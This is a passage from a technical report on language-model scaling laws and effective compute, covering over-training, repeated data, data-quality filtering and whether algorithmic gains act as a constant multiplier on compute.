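Unequal exponents do not stop compute from summarizing compute-optimal runs. Putting the optimal N and D back into the Chinchilla law gives

L = E + K × C^(−ab/(a+b)),

where K is a constant. Each budget has one best model size and one best number of tokens, so two compute-optimal runs with the same compute have the same loss. This works for the same reason that spending can measure a group of goods with fixed relative prices. In logarithms the constraint C = 6ND is an ordinary budget: log N plus log D equals a fixed amount, and both inputs have a price of 1.

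When the exponents differ, a developer can't scale up efficiently by keeping the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed. Suppose a developer training a chess model finds the best ratio for a small run, then keeps it while increasing compute 1,000-fold. The large run will have about six times too many tokens per parameter. Under the fitted law, its effective compute will be about 680 times that of the small run, instead of 1,000 times. With the replicated language constants, keeping the ratio fixed wastes less than 1% of the compute.

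Compute can also predict loss when the ratio of tokens to parameters is not optimal, as long as that ratio stays the same. Videau and colleagues sorted the Farseer runs into 14 groups, each with its own ratio, and fitted a separate power law in compute to each group's lower-compute runs. The 14 curves predicted the losses of the highest-compute runs with an average error of 1%. A forecaster who follows one developer with a stable ratio may therefore be able to predict loss well from compute alone. To compare developers with different ratios, the forecaster also needs to know which curve applies to each.

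### Over-trained models

Many developers deliberately train models on far more than the 20 tokens per parameter that the Chinchilla rule recommends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that they do this because a small model is cheap to run. The Chinchilla rule minimizes loss for a given training budget and ignores the compute needed to run the model afterward. Generating each token takes compute roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a company that expects many users can save more compute by shrinking the model than it loses by over-training it. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts current practice for such models at about 2,000 tokens per parameter.

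The replicated law gives a rough estimate of how misleading raw compute is in this case. Its constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. With 10^23 FLOP, the optimal model has 29.4 billion parameters and trains on 566 billion tokens. The terms for finite model size and finite data are then 0.110 and 0.105, and adding them to E gives a loss of 2.032.

If the model instead has a quarter of the parameters and trains on four times the tokens, it uses the same compute. The parameter term rises by a factor of 4^0.3478 to 0.178, and the data term falls by a factor of 4^0.3658 to 0.063. The loss is 2.059.

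To convert this into effective compute, we need the budget at which an optimal run would also have a loss of 2.059. Along the optimal path, the loss above E is proportional to C^(−ab/(a+b)), and ab/(a+b) is 0.178 here. The loss above E is 0.2149 for the optimal run and 0.2414 for the smaller model, so

C′ = 10^23 × (0.2149/0.2414)^(1/0.178) ≈ 5.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Physical compute (FLOP) | Loss |
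|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 29.4 billion | 566 billion | 19 | 10^23 | 2.032 |
| Over-trained | 7.4 billion | 2.26 trillion | 308 | 10^23 | 2.059 |
| Optimal, with the same loss as the over-trained run | 21.1 billion | 411 billion | 20 | 5.2 × 10^22 | 2.059 |

The over-trained run's effective compute is about half of its physical compute. Under the Chinchilla law, this fraction depends only on how many times smaller than optimal the model is, so it would be the same at any budget if that ratio stayed fixed. At 2,000 tokens per parameter and 10^23 FLOP, the fraction falls to about 18%, though this figure is less certain because the additive law is least accurate for such unbalanced runs.

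Effective compute corrects the comparison of losses, but the two runs with a loss of 2.059 would still respond differently to more data or parameters. Doubling the tokens would lower the loss by 0.026 for the 21-billion-parameter model and by 0.014 for the over-trained model. Doubling the parameters would lower it by 0.027 and 0.038, respectively. The runs are at different points on the same isoquant, where parameters and tokens substitute for each other at different rates.

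### If only the product mattered

If loss depended on parameters (N) and tokens (D) only through their product ND, raw compute would be a perfect index for every run, however unbalanced. Each isoquant, or curve of equal loss, would also be a curve of constant compute. A billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens would match a 10-million-parameter model trained on 2 trillion. Every split of the same compute between parameters and tokens, including over-training a small model, would give the same loss.

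In ordinary pretraining, loss depends on how compute is divided between model size and amount of data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets and plotted loss against model size. The curves have a clear valley, with higher losses for models that are too small or too large. They would be flat if only the product of model size and amount of data mattered.

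Under a multiplicative law, L = E + A/(N^a × D^b), the substitution rate between model size N and data D is aD/(bN). This rate depends only on the ratio of D to N, so the law is homothetic whatever its exponents. The right index for summarizing the two inputs is N^a × D^b, which is equivalent to compute only if a = b. If the exponents differ, shifting compute toward the input with the larger exponent always lowers loss, so there is no best split.

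Such a law does fit one kind of training well. Fu and Zhan (2026), in *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval*, fine-tuned small pretrained models to match search queries with relevant passages. They used 35 combinations of model size and number of unique training examples (5,000 to 320,000), and recorded the lowest loss each model reached before it began to overfit. The multiplicative law explained 99% of the variation in this loss, compared with 96% for the Chinchilla form, and its typical error was less than half as large. The exponents were 0.16 for parameters and 0.21 for examples, and the fitted value of E was zero.

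These exponents are so close that the product of the two inputs seems to nearly determine the loss. But this product does not measure compute here, because the models passed over their examples many times and needed different numbers of steps to reach their lowest loss. Fu and Zhan also fitted the number of steps, and estimated that compute used for a larger model is about 1.46 times as effective as compute used for more examples. This ratio would be 1 if compute were an exact index. The estimate leaves out the compute used to pretrain the larger models. The additive form is therefore not universal, and the result gives little reason to use raw compute as the index for unbalanced pretraining runs.

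### What a repeated token is worth

The Chinchilla law assumes that every token is new. A developer who runs out of text can still increase D by training on the same text again, and each full pass is called an epoch. The number of unique tokens, U, then becomes a separate input. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models to measure how much repeated tokens help compared with new ones.

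They assumed that each further pass over the data is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. Adding up the passes gives a geometric series, which they approximated as

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)).

R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of epochs, and D′ is the number of fresh tokens that would have been equally useful. The constant R* sets how quickly repeats lose value. A fit to 182 runs gave R* = 15.4, so each repeat is worth about 6% less than the previous one.

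| Epochs | Tokens processed | Equivalent fresh tokens | Value of one more token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 U | 1 U | 100% |
| 4 | 4 U | 3.7 U | 82% |
| 16 | 16 U | 10.6 U | 38% |
| 40 | 40 U | 15.2 U | 8% |
| No limit | No limit | 16.4 U | 0% |

The first few repeats are almost as useful as new data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that trained once on 178 billion tokens. A similar formula covers parameters beyond the optimal number for U tokens. These lose value faster than repeated data does, with a constant of 5.3 instead of 15.4. Muennighoff and colleagues therefore recommend somewhat smaller models and more epochs than the Chinchilla law implies when data is scarce.

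The formula violates weak separability when U, the number of unique tokens, is left out of the index. With the formula's constants and fresh data, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens has a loss of 2.608, as does one with 0.5 billion parameters trained on 50 billion tokens, so the two lie on the same isoquant. If each has only 1 billion unique tokens to repeat, the losses become 2.866 and 2.855, and the two are no longer on the same isoquant. The difference is small, but it means that no index of parameters and processed tokens alone can be exact both for fresh data and for 1 billion unique tokens.

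Including U in the group solves the problem within this formula. N, D and U together have a homothetic index because the fit uses the same exponent for parameters and data, and the number of repeats stays the same if all three inputs double.

Later measurements cast doubt on this result. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs. They compared each repeated run with a single epoch on the same data and with a run of the same length on fresh data. A second epoch was nearly as good as fresh data in every case. By eight epochs, a repeated token was worth on average about 0.65 of a fresh token in runs with 300 tokens per parameter, but zero or less in runs with 5, so a single constant such as R* cannot describe both.

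They found that the extra loss from repetition, compared with the same amount of fresh data, is about 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte, where

z = R × N/U.

The penalty for repeating data grows with the number of repeats and the size of the model, N, and shrinks with the amount of unique data, U. If N and U both double while the number of epochs stays the same, z does not change, but the other two terms of the loss shrink. The rates at which the inputs substitute for one another therefore depend on scale, so even the index of all three inputs is not homothetic.

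*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also gives repetition a separate penalty. Repeated tokens keep reducing the data term of the Chinchilla law, but they add an overfitting penalty that grows faster than linearly with the ratio of model size to unique data.

The two approaches imply different responses to scarce data. Under the 2023 formula, extra epochs take priority over extra parameters, while under Chai and Xiong's fit, the best number of tokens per parameter is slightly lower than with fresh data. In both, the best trade-off between model size and tokens depends on how much unique text there is.

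### Where added compute stops replacing data

In the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, repeating data can raise the effective number of tokens to at most 16.4 times the number of unique tokens. Adding parameters can raise the effective number of parameters to at most 6.3 times the number that is optimal for one epoch. Together, these limits cap effective compute at about 95 times that of a single compute-optimal epoch on the same text, however much physical compute is used.

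Training with too many epochs or parameters can make a model memorize its training text, so that its accuracy on new text falls instead of leveling off. Muennighoff and colleagues observed this but left such runs out of the fit because their formula cannot represent them. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, about a quarter of the runs that repeated data and had a one-epoch run for comparison ended with a higher loss than the one-epoch run.

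With 0.5 billion unique tokens, Chai and Xiong predict the lowest loss for a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs. That run uses about 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 40 times the compute needed to train a compute-optimal model for one epoch on the same data. They predict that more compute would raise the loss, whether it went to a larger model, more epochs or both. With 1 billion unique tokens, the predicted best run trains a model with 297 million parameters for 5.6 epochs and uses 10^19 FLOP, nearly four times as much compute as the best run with half the data.

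Their penalty explains the factor of four. Since total tokens equal the number of epochs times U, z equals C/(6U²) − N/U. After many epochs the first term dominates, so the penalty depends mainly on compute divided by the square of the unique data. A developer who increases compute tenfold therefore needs about three times as much unique text to keep the penalty about the same.

The turning point is not a fixed property of the data. On 100 million unique tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues found their best loss at about 7,000 times the compute of a one-epoch optimal run, far beyond the 40-fold limit for the recipe that Chai and Xiong used. Kim and colleagues showed how much the recipe matters by training on 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. With standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they chose the best number of epochs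 for each. They then raised weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters toward zero and discourages memorization, to as much as 30 times its usual value. Loss now fell steadily with model size, following

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

with N in billions of parameters.

Better regularization removed the turning point, but the loss still had a lower limit. With those 200 million tokens, the formula gives a loss of 3.47 at 1.4 billion parameters and 3.43 for an infinitely large model, so spending more compute on model size could reduce the loss by at most 0.04. At that limit, the isoquant runs parallel to the compute axis, and the substitution rate between compute and data has no finite value.

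Other uses of compute can reach a lower minimum loss. Kim and colleagues trained many separate models with 300 million parameters each and averaged their predictions. They estimated that an unlimited number of these models would reach a loss of 3.34, or 3.27 with settings chosen for the models together rather than for a single model. Increasing both the size and the number of models lowered the loss further. They estimated that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match that result, even with infinite compute. The rate at which compute replaces data therefore depends on the training algorithm, which is not among the inputs being summarized.

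Models trained with the same number of parameters, unique tokens and epochs can still reach different losses. Chai and Xiong kept all three the same and changed only the order of the text. Repeating each portion several times in a row before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the repeats out.

According to figures that Kim and colleagues cite, pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows about 3%. If developers have no other source of data, unique tokens per unit of compute must fall quickly. An effective-compute trend fitted while text was plentiful would then overstate the gains from further compute, and forecasters would have to track unique data as a separate input.

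## Data quality

The scaling laws above treat every fresh token as equally useful. Developers know better: they discard most of the web text they collect, because a model trained on the rest usually does better for the same compute. Forecasters often count this improvement as one more factor in effective compute. That is exact only if a corpus of quality Q adds one more fixed multiplier to the form G(AC), with A for the recipe and C for compute:

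performance = G(A × Q × C).

For one effective-compute number to include data quality, the gain from switching to a better corpus must be the same at every compute budget and with every training recipe, and it must multiply with the gain from a better recipe. An index that only ranks corpora requires only that the ranking not depend on anything outside the data.

### Seven recipes and seven corpora

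In September 2026, Patel and Han published a direct test of the multiplier. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public corpus and one openly published model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The corpora range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and more carefully filtered. They trained combinations of recipe and corpus from scratch at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, searching for the best model size each time. They scored the models on OLMES, an average of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks.

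Patel and Han measured the effects of a newer corpus and a newer training recipe at 10^19 FLOP. The corpus alone was equivalent to multiplying compute by 12.0, and the recipe alone by 3.7. Changing both was equivalent to multiplying compute by only about 15, compared with the 44 or so expected if each were a fixed multiplier.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year (one standard deviation either side) | Gain over six years |
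|---|---|---|
| Recipe only | 1.24 (1.19 to 1.29) | 3.7 |
| Corpus only | 1.51 (1.45 to 1.57) | 12.0 |
| Both, if the gains multiplied | 1.87 | 44 |
| Both, as measured | 1.57 (1.49 to 1.65) | 15 |

The stated noise does not easily explain the gap, because even the low ends of the two separate gains multiply to about 26 over six years, while the high end of the joint gain is about 20. But Patel and Han warn that the true uncertainty about recipes is larger, because they tuned little besides the learning rate. The benchmarks may also contribute to the gap. If small models often score near chance, scores flatten at low budgets, where the joint gain has to appear.

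Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two gains as mostly independent. Their evidence is a grid of all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. Giving each recipe and each corpus a fixed number of points explains 88% of the variance in scores, so corpora that do well with one recipe tend to do well with the others. This is consistent with the shortfall in the joint gain, because gains that add in points multiply in compute only if every combination gains the same number of points from each tenfold increase in compute. The unexplained 12% isn't negligible, since its standard deviation is about a third of that of the scores. It mixes noise with real interaction, which one run per combination can't separate.

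The grid covers a single budget, so it cannot show whether the data gain is the same at every scale, and it may not be. The Pile, a diverse collection from 22 sources, did much worse than OpenWebText, but Patel and Han expect it to do better than OpenWebText at larger scales because it contains far more text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 5.8 trillion and would have to repeat OpenWebText more than 600 times, so the gain from a large modern corpus over OpenWebText would be much more than 12. Careful filtering, however, may help less at larger scales because, as Patel and Han suggest, large models have enough spare capacity to absorb poor text. They did not test synthetic data or newly written expert data, which frontier developers also use.

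Other estimates of the data gain are lower. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) put the gain from data selection at no more than 3-fold, based on earlier literature, and considered even that highly uncertain. They also found that combined algorithmic improvements yield less than the product of their separate gains.

### The gain depends on the test

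Loss is a less noisy measure than benchmark scores, but a model's loss on its own training corpus is not a valid way to compare corpora. Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, point out that easier text gives a lower loss whatever its quality. A corpus of repetitive boilerplate, for example, would give a very low loss. Testing every model on the same text avoids this problem but favors corpora that resemble the test text.

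Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) found in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that a model's loss on high-quality text can get worse while its benchmark scores improve. They studied a popular filter that trains a classifier to distinguish a small high-quality collection from ordinary web text, then keeps the web pages that most resemble the collection. Stricter filtering generally raised the accuracy of their 350-million-parameter models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But for most of the collections they tried, the loss on the high-quality collection fell and then rose as filtering became stricter. With two of them, strict filtering left the loss higher than no filtering. The same filter can therefore have a compute-equivalent gain above 1 on the science questions and below 1 on the high-quality text.

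The gain also varies between benchmarks. Mizrahi and colleagues ranked web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions and kept the top 10%. Compared with no filtering, the gain was 10.4-fold on ARC-Easy, 5.2-fold on MMLU's exam questions and 1.8-fold on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. The ranking of two corpora can even reverse between benchmarks. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on text chosen to match ten standard benchmarks scored 66.5 on them, while a model trained on DCLM-Baseline, a widely used general-purpose corpus, scored 64.8. On 39 other benchmarks, the first model scored 44.2 and the second 46.3. Giving each corpus a single value of Q therefore cannot rank the two correctly on both sets of benchmarks.

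DCLM-Baseline is also the source of a well-known efficiency estimate. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, filtered it from 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept 3.8 trillion. Their 7-billion-parameter model performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B on an average of 53 tasks, with 6.6 times less training compute. But Llama 3 8B was also trained on more tokens per parameter, about 1,900 compared with about 380. Under the replicated Chinchilla law, that extra over-training would account for a factor of roughly 2.6. The 6.6 therefore clearly reflects more than Q, although the 2.6 is a rough estimate.

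### Stable rankings and growing pools

Rankings of corpora change less with scale than multipliers do. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of curating data and found that results at 7 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with results at 400 million and 0.98 with results at 3 billion. For *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes on 25 corpora. According to Ai2, the institute behind the project, the ranking at a size such as 150 million parameters correctly predicts which of two corpora is better at 1 billion about 80% of the time. In *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025), which covers models that link images and text, one filtered dataset beats its rivals across scales with both architectures tested.

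These results support a rough ordering of corpora, but the design of the DataComp-LM benchmark favors an ordering that is stable across scales. At each of its five scales, participants start with about 57 tokens of raw text for every token they will train on, so a filter that keeps 2% of the text forces about the same amount of repetition at every scale. Frontier developers don't have a constant ratio like this, because the web doesn't grow in proportion to their compute. Mizrahi and colleagues note that the top 10% of one large web corpus, Nemotron-CC, contains only 630 billion tokens, while production models typically train on more than 15 trillion. Training on 15 trillion tokens from that top 10% alone would require repeating it about 24 times.

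### The best filter changes with compute

When the supply of text is fixed, strict filtering can go from the best choice to the worst as training gets longer. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained models that match images with captions on a pool of 128 million pairs. A filter that kept the best 10% raised average accuracy by 7.5 percentage points when training covered 128 million examples. Beyond about 450 million examples, the unfiltered pool did better because the model had trained on each filtered pair more than 30 times. Image–caption models typically train for many more epochs than language models, so this crossover point does not apply to language models.

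In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found the same reversal in language models. They applied five filters to 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl, and the strictest kept 2.1%. At low compute the raw text was the worst choice. With enough training, models of 330 million parameters or more reached a lower loss on the raw text than on any filtered version, while a model of 15 million parameters showed no sign of ever doing so. The value of poor text thus depends on model size. Even pages with their words in random order eventually helped the 330-million-parameter model, although they hurt the smallest one.

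When raw text gives the lowest loss that any amount of compute can reach, more training on the filtered corpus can never match it, so the filtered corpus has no effective-compute equivalent. Frontier models are far from that point. Mohri and colleagues project that, for the full 240-trillion-token pool, training on unfiltered text will overtake training on text filtered with RefinedWeb, a standard filter, at around 10^30 FLOP. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs today. The projection extrapolates from pools of at most 10 billion tokens, and their experiments did not include post-training or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The direction of change still applies to frontier models, so developers can expect the best filter to become less strict as compute grows faster than the supply of text.

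Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, give a formula for this effect. At the Chinese company ByteDance, they sorted web text into six quality buckets and trained models on mixtures that repeated the best text to different degrees. A power law in compute, fitted to models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, was too optimistic for larger ones. They replaced compute with a quantity they call information, in which repeated text adds less and less. In their formula, when the model has already repeated the text in bucket d an average of R_d times, one more token from it adds an amount proportional to

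f_d × e^(−λR_d / log K).

Here f_d is the quality of the bucket, K is the total number of training tokens, and λ increases with model size. The substitution rate between buckets d and e is the ratio of two such terms:

(f_d / f_e) × e^(−λ(R_d − R_e) / log K).

The rate at which tokens from one bucket substitute for tokens from another depends on model size, through λ, unless both buckets have been repeated equally often. The Leontief–Sono condition therefore fails for an index of the data alone. In the fit, f is about 2.5 times as high for the best bucket as for the next. Suppose a run has used the best bucket 10 times and the next one twice. Another token from the best bucket is then worth 1.13 tokens from the next if λ/log K is 0.10, but only 0.96 if a larger model raises λ/log K to 0.12.

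Under the fitted law, the best mixture therefore depends on the model's size and the number of training tokens. With 300 billion training tokens drawn from a source of 500 billion, the best 5% of the text should make up 76% of the training data for a model with 1.2 billion parameters, but 55% for one with 7 billion. If the larger model trains on a trillion tokens, the share falls to 40%. Information predicted the loss of new runs, some with up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion tokens, with an average error of 0.15%. A single index can therefore work well when it combines model size, quality and repetition, at least for the average of five benchmarks that the team used as its output.

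Repetition may not be the whole explanation. Mizrahi and colleagues trained without repeating data and still found that larger runs did best with looser filters. Their fit for the best percentage of text to keep is

F = 4 × 10^−5 × C^0.25,

which gives 4% at 10^20 FLOP and about 22% at 10^23. They compared only four settings, from 3% to 100%, and the fitted runs stopped short of 10^22 FLOP, so the upper end is an extrapolation. Nait Saada and colleagues ran a similar comparison and saw no clear trend once they allowed for noise. They suspect that the extrapolation explains the disagreement. The case for compute-dependent filtering is therefore much stronger when good text is scarce, which is the situation at the frontier.

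### Data composition and the size–data split

Data quality can also change the trade-off between parameters and tokens. The clearest measurement comes from particle physics. In *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition*, Uslu, Whiteson and colleagues (2026) trained models to classify jets, the sprays of particles that high-energy collisions produce. They pretrained models of 12 sizes on different mixtures of simulated jets, each containing 25.6 million jets, then fine-tuned them all on the same task. For each mixture, they estimated how the best model size grows with fine-tuning compute.

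| Pretraining data | Best model size | Growth in best model size over a 1,000-fold increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | C^0.52 | × 36 |
| Ordinary jets from quarks and gluons | C^0.53 | × 38 |
| The same, plus two-pronged jets from hypothetical particles | C^0.27 | × 6 |
| The same, plus three- and four-pronged jets | C^0.22 | × 5 |

This directly fails the Leontief–Sono test. At the best split, the effects of the two inputs balance, so the substitution rate equals D/N. Two power laws with different exponents can give the same best split at one budget at most. At any other budget, changing the pretraining mixture moves the best split, so the substitution rate at the old split must have changed. The mixture lies outside the group of fine-tuning inputs, so no index of model size and fine-tuning data can hold for every mixture.

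The result is fairly robust for jets. A second method gave 0.54 without pretraining and 0.25 with the full mixture, although it fitted the data poorly and gave a different result from the first method for ordinary jets. But the largest model had only 10.5 million parameters, and the richer mixtures were both more diverse and closer to the final task, so the experiment does not show which property mattered. Its compute figure also excludes pretraining.

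*ScalingFilter* (2024) cites language-model experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek in which better text shifted the best use of extra compute toward larger models. In the jet experiments, better pretraining data shifted it toward more data instead. The findings are compatible because DeepSeek varied the quality of the tokens it was counting, while the physicists varied an earlier stage of training. In both cases, the best split between model size and data quantity depends on which data is used, so a forecaster cannot assume that a ratio measured on one corpus applies to another.

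Removing a subject from the training text can change the slope of the scaling curve. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), models trained without text from a chosen domain improved more slowly on that domain as compute increased. If loss falls as C^(−α) with the full corpus and as C^(−β) with the filtered one, the effective compute of a filtered run is proportional to C^(β/α), and its ratio to physical compute changes as C^(β/α − 1). If, for illustration, α is 0.10 and β is 0.08, every tenfold increase in compute cuts that ratio by 37%. These experiments targeted the domain deliberately, but a quality filter that happens to remove some of the text on a subject could have a similar effect on tests of that subject.

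## Better algorithms as a multiplier on compute

Removing a subject from the training text changes the slope of a model's scaling curve for that subject, so the lost efficiency grows with compute. A new algorithm can also change a curve's slope, but the form G(AC) only allows it to shift the curve sideways. Forecasters who rely on this form therefore need the old and new curves to be parallel, much as Fisher's theorem requires one new machine to equal a fixed number of old ones.

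### Shifted and tilted curves

Suppose that an old recipe has a loss of E + K/C^g and a new one has a loss of E + K′/C^g′. The irreducible loss E is the same for both because it reflects how unpredictable the text is. The exponents g and g′ describe how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. If the old recipe uses compute C, the new recipe reaches the same loss with compute C_new, where

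K/C^g = K′/C_new^g′.

Solving for C_new and dividing gives the compute-equivalent gain:

C/C_new = (K/K′)^(1/g′) × C^(1 − g/g′).

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is constant. The two recipes then give parallel lines on a log-log plot of the loss above E against compute. An improvement that cuts the loss above E by the same percentage at every scale multiplies effective compute by a constant factor. When g is 0.08, a 5% cut is equivalent to using 1.9 times as much compute.

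If g′ is larger than g, the gain grows with compute. For example, g could be 0.08 and g′ could be 0.10, with the curves crossing at 10^18 FLOP.

| Compute, old recipe (FLOP) | Compute for the same loss, new recipe (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 1.6 × 10^17 | 0.63 |
| 10^18 | 10^18 | 1 |
| 10^21 | 2.5 × 10^20 | 4 |
| 10^23 | 10^22 | 10 |

As the old recipe's compute rises 100,000-fold, from 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP, the gain rises tenfold, because 1 − g/g′ is 0.2 and 100,000^0.2 is 10. Below 10^18 FLOP, the new recipe does worse than the old one, so a researcher who tested it only on runs that small would reject it.

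The C in this formula is the old recipe's compute. A developer who has already switched knows the compute of their own runs, C_new, and the gain grows as C_new^(g′/g − 1). The exponent is then 0.25, so a 100,000-fold increase in C_new multiplies the gain by about 18.

Small errors in the exponents change the result a lot over such distances. If g′ were 0.095, the tenfold rise in the table would be about sixfold, and if it were 0.105, about 16-fold. The result also depends on the assumption that both recipes have the same irreducible loss, E. If the new recipe's were lower, it could eventually reach losses that the old recipe cannot reach with any amount of compute, and the gain at those losses would be infinite.

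### An estimate that assumes parallel curves

A well-known estimate of algorithmic progress comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, along with their losses on standard test texts. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla law in which each year of progress multiplies the effective number of parameters and tokens:

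N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀)),

where Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. The rates α′ and β′ do not depend on the size of the run, so the model treats algorithmic progress as a sideways shift.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The conference version of the paper gives a wider 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. Extending the central trend from 2014 to 2023 gives about a 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute would have grown about 22-billion-fold.

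Ho and colleagues called this extrapolation naive. They never observed a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data, and they warned that it ignores how the value of an algorithm can change with scale. They also fitted models in which the exponents change over time, and these predicted held-out results almost as well as the preferred model. We therefore can't confidently determine from the historical record whether better algorithms shifted the scaling curve or changed its slope, partly because better algorithms and bigger training budgets arrived together.

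Their figure for the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, rests on the same assumption. They assumed that it reduces the fitted loss by the same percentage at every scale, and estimated that percentage at 4.6%. The resulting gain is 6.6-fold at 10^22 FLOP and 7.2-fold at 10^25, with wide intervals around both. The estimated gain could hardly have varied much with scale, because the fitted model could not represent such variation.

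### LSTMs and Transformers

Gundlach and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) tested the assumption by training an older design, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), alongside the newer Transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory, while a Transformer lets each token draw directly on all the tokens before it.

One study trained models of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters on C4, a public collection of web text, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. The loss above an assumed floor of 1.9 fell with training compute C as C^−0.067 for the LSTM and as C^−0.093 for a modern Transformer. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach a lower target. The fitted exponents imply that this gain grows as the LSTM's compute to the power 0.28, so a rise from 7.9 to 29 takes about a hundredfold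 increase in that compute.

The changes to the Transformer since 2017 look much more like a shift. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer by undoing four of them: the new activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input), the new method of keeping signals within a stable range, the new encoding of word positions, and the new learning-rate schedule. Its scaling exponent was 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093. If that small difference is real, the modern version's gain would grow about 1.6-fold over a 100,000-fold increase in compute, which is modest compared with the LSTM result.

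Even when each change gives a constant gain, the gains may not multiply. When the team undid the four changes one at a time in a model with 3.6 million parameters, the separate gains multiplied to 3.55, but undoing all four together gave a gain of only 1.33. For the whole step from LSTM to modern Transformer, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7, while the measured joint gain was 7.9. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it may do worse than in the Model T because the other parts no longer suit it. Undoing one change at a time can overstate its value for the same reason.

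The size of this shortfall is uncertain because the estimate of the joint gain depends on the method. Curves fitted across many model sizes give 1.33, while individual training curves give 2.7, which is much closer to 3.55.

### How the choice of model size became more costly

An improvement can depend on scale even if it leaves the architecture and the exponents a and b of the Chinchilla law alone. When Kaplan and colleagues advised developers in 2020 to favor larger models, their rule was to make the model grow as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27. Under this rule, the loss is

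L = E + k₁/C^(0.73a) + k₂/C^(0.27b),

where k₁ and k₂ are constants. With Hoffmann's published values for a and b, the exponents of C are about 0.25 and 0.076. At large budgets the second term dominates, because the rule gives the model too little data, and that term falls very slowly. With the best split, the loss above E falls as about C^−0.15. The gap between the two curves therefore widens as compute grows, although each token and each parameter is as useful as before.

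Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the gain from switching to the best split, which gives the values below.

| Compute (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter, 2020 rule | Tokens per parameter, best split | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 67 | 26 | 1.1 |
| 10^20 | 8 | 40 | 1.2 |
| 10^22 | 1 | 63 | 3.4 |
| 10^24 | 0.12 | 98 | 18 |

The table uses Hoffmann's original constants. With the replicated constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, the gain is 2.2 at 10^22 FLOP and 7.8 at 10^24. The size of the gain is therefore uncertain, but it grows with compute with either set of constants.

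Developers only partly followed the older rule. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, used 1.44 tokens per parameter, whereas the rule would have prescribed less than 0.1 at PaLM's budget of about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Under Hoffmann's original constants, the best split between parameters and tokens would have reached PaLM's loss with about 3.6 times less compute. Using a different calculation, Ho and colleagues similarly estimated a gain of about 4 times for models of PaLM's size and 1.75 times for models the size of GPT-2. Measuring progress from the rule as written would therefore overstate the gain over what developers actually did.

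### From 7.9-fold to 3,360-fold

At the loss that a Transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of only about 76, compared with the estimate of 22,000. They got this by multiplying the measured 7.9 by estimates from the literature: 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens.

Extending their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a frontier budget in 2023, gives a very different total of about 3,360-fold. The step from LSTM to an early Transformer contributes a factor of 352, the change in how developers split their compute 3.7, and the improvements assumed to be scale-invariant 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the first two account for 88% of the total. The remaining gap to 22,000 is a factor of 6.5, which better data, better tokenization or improvements outside the study might explain.

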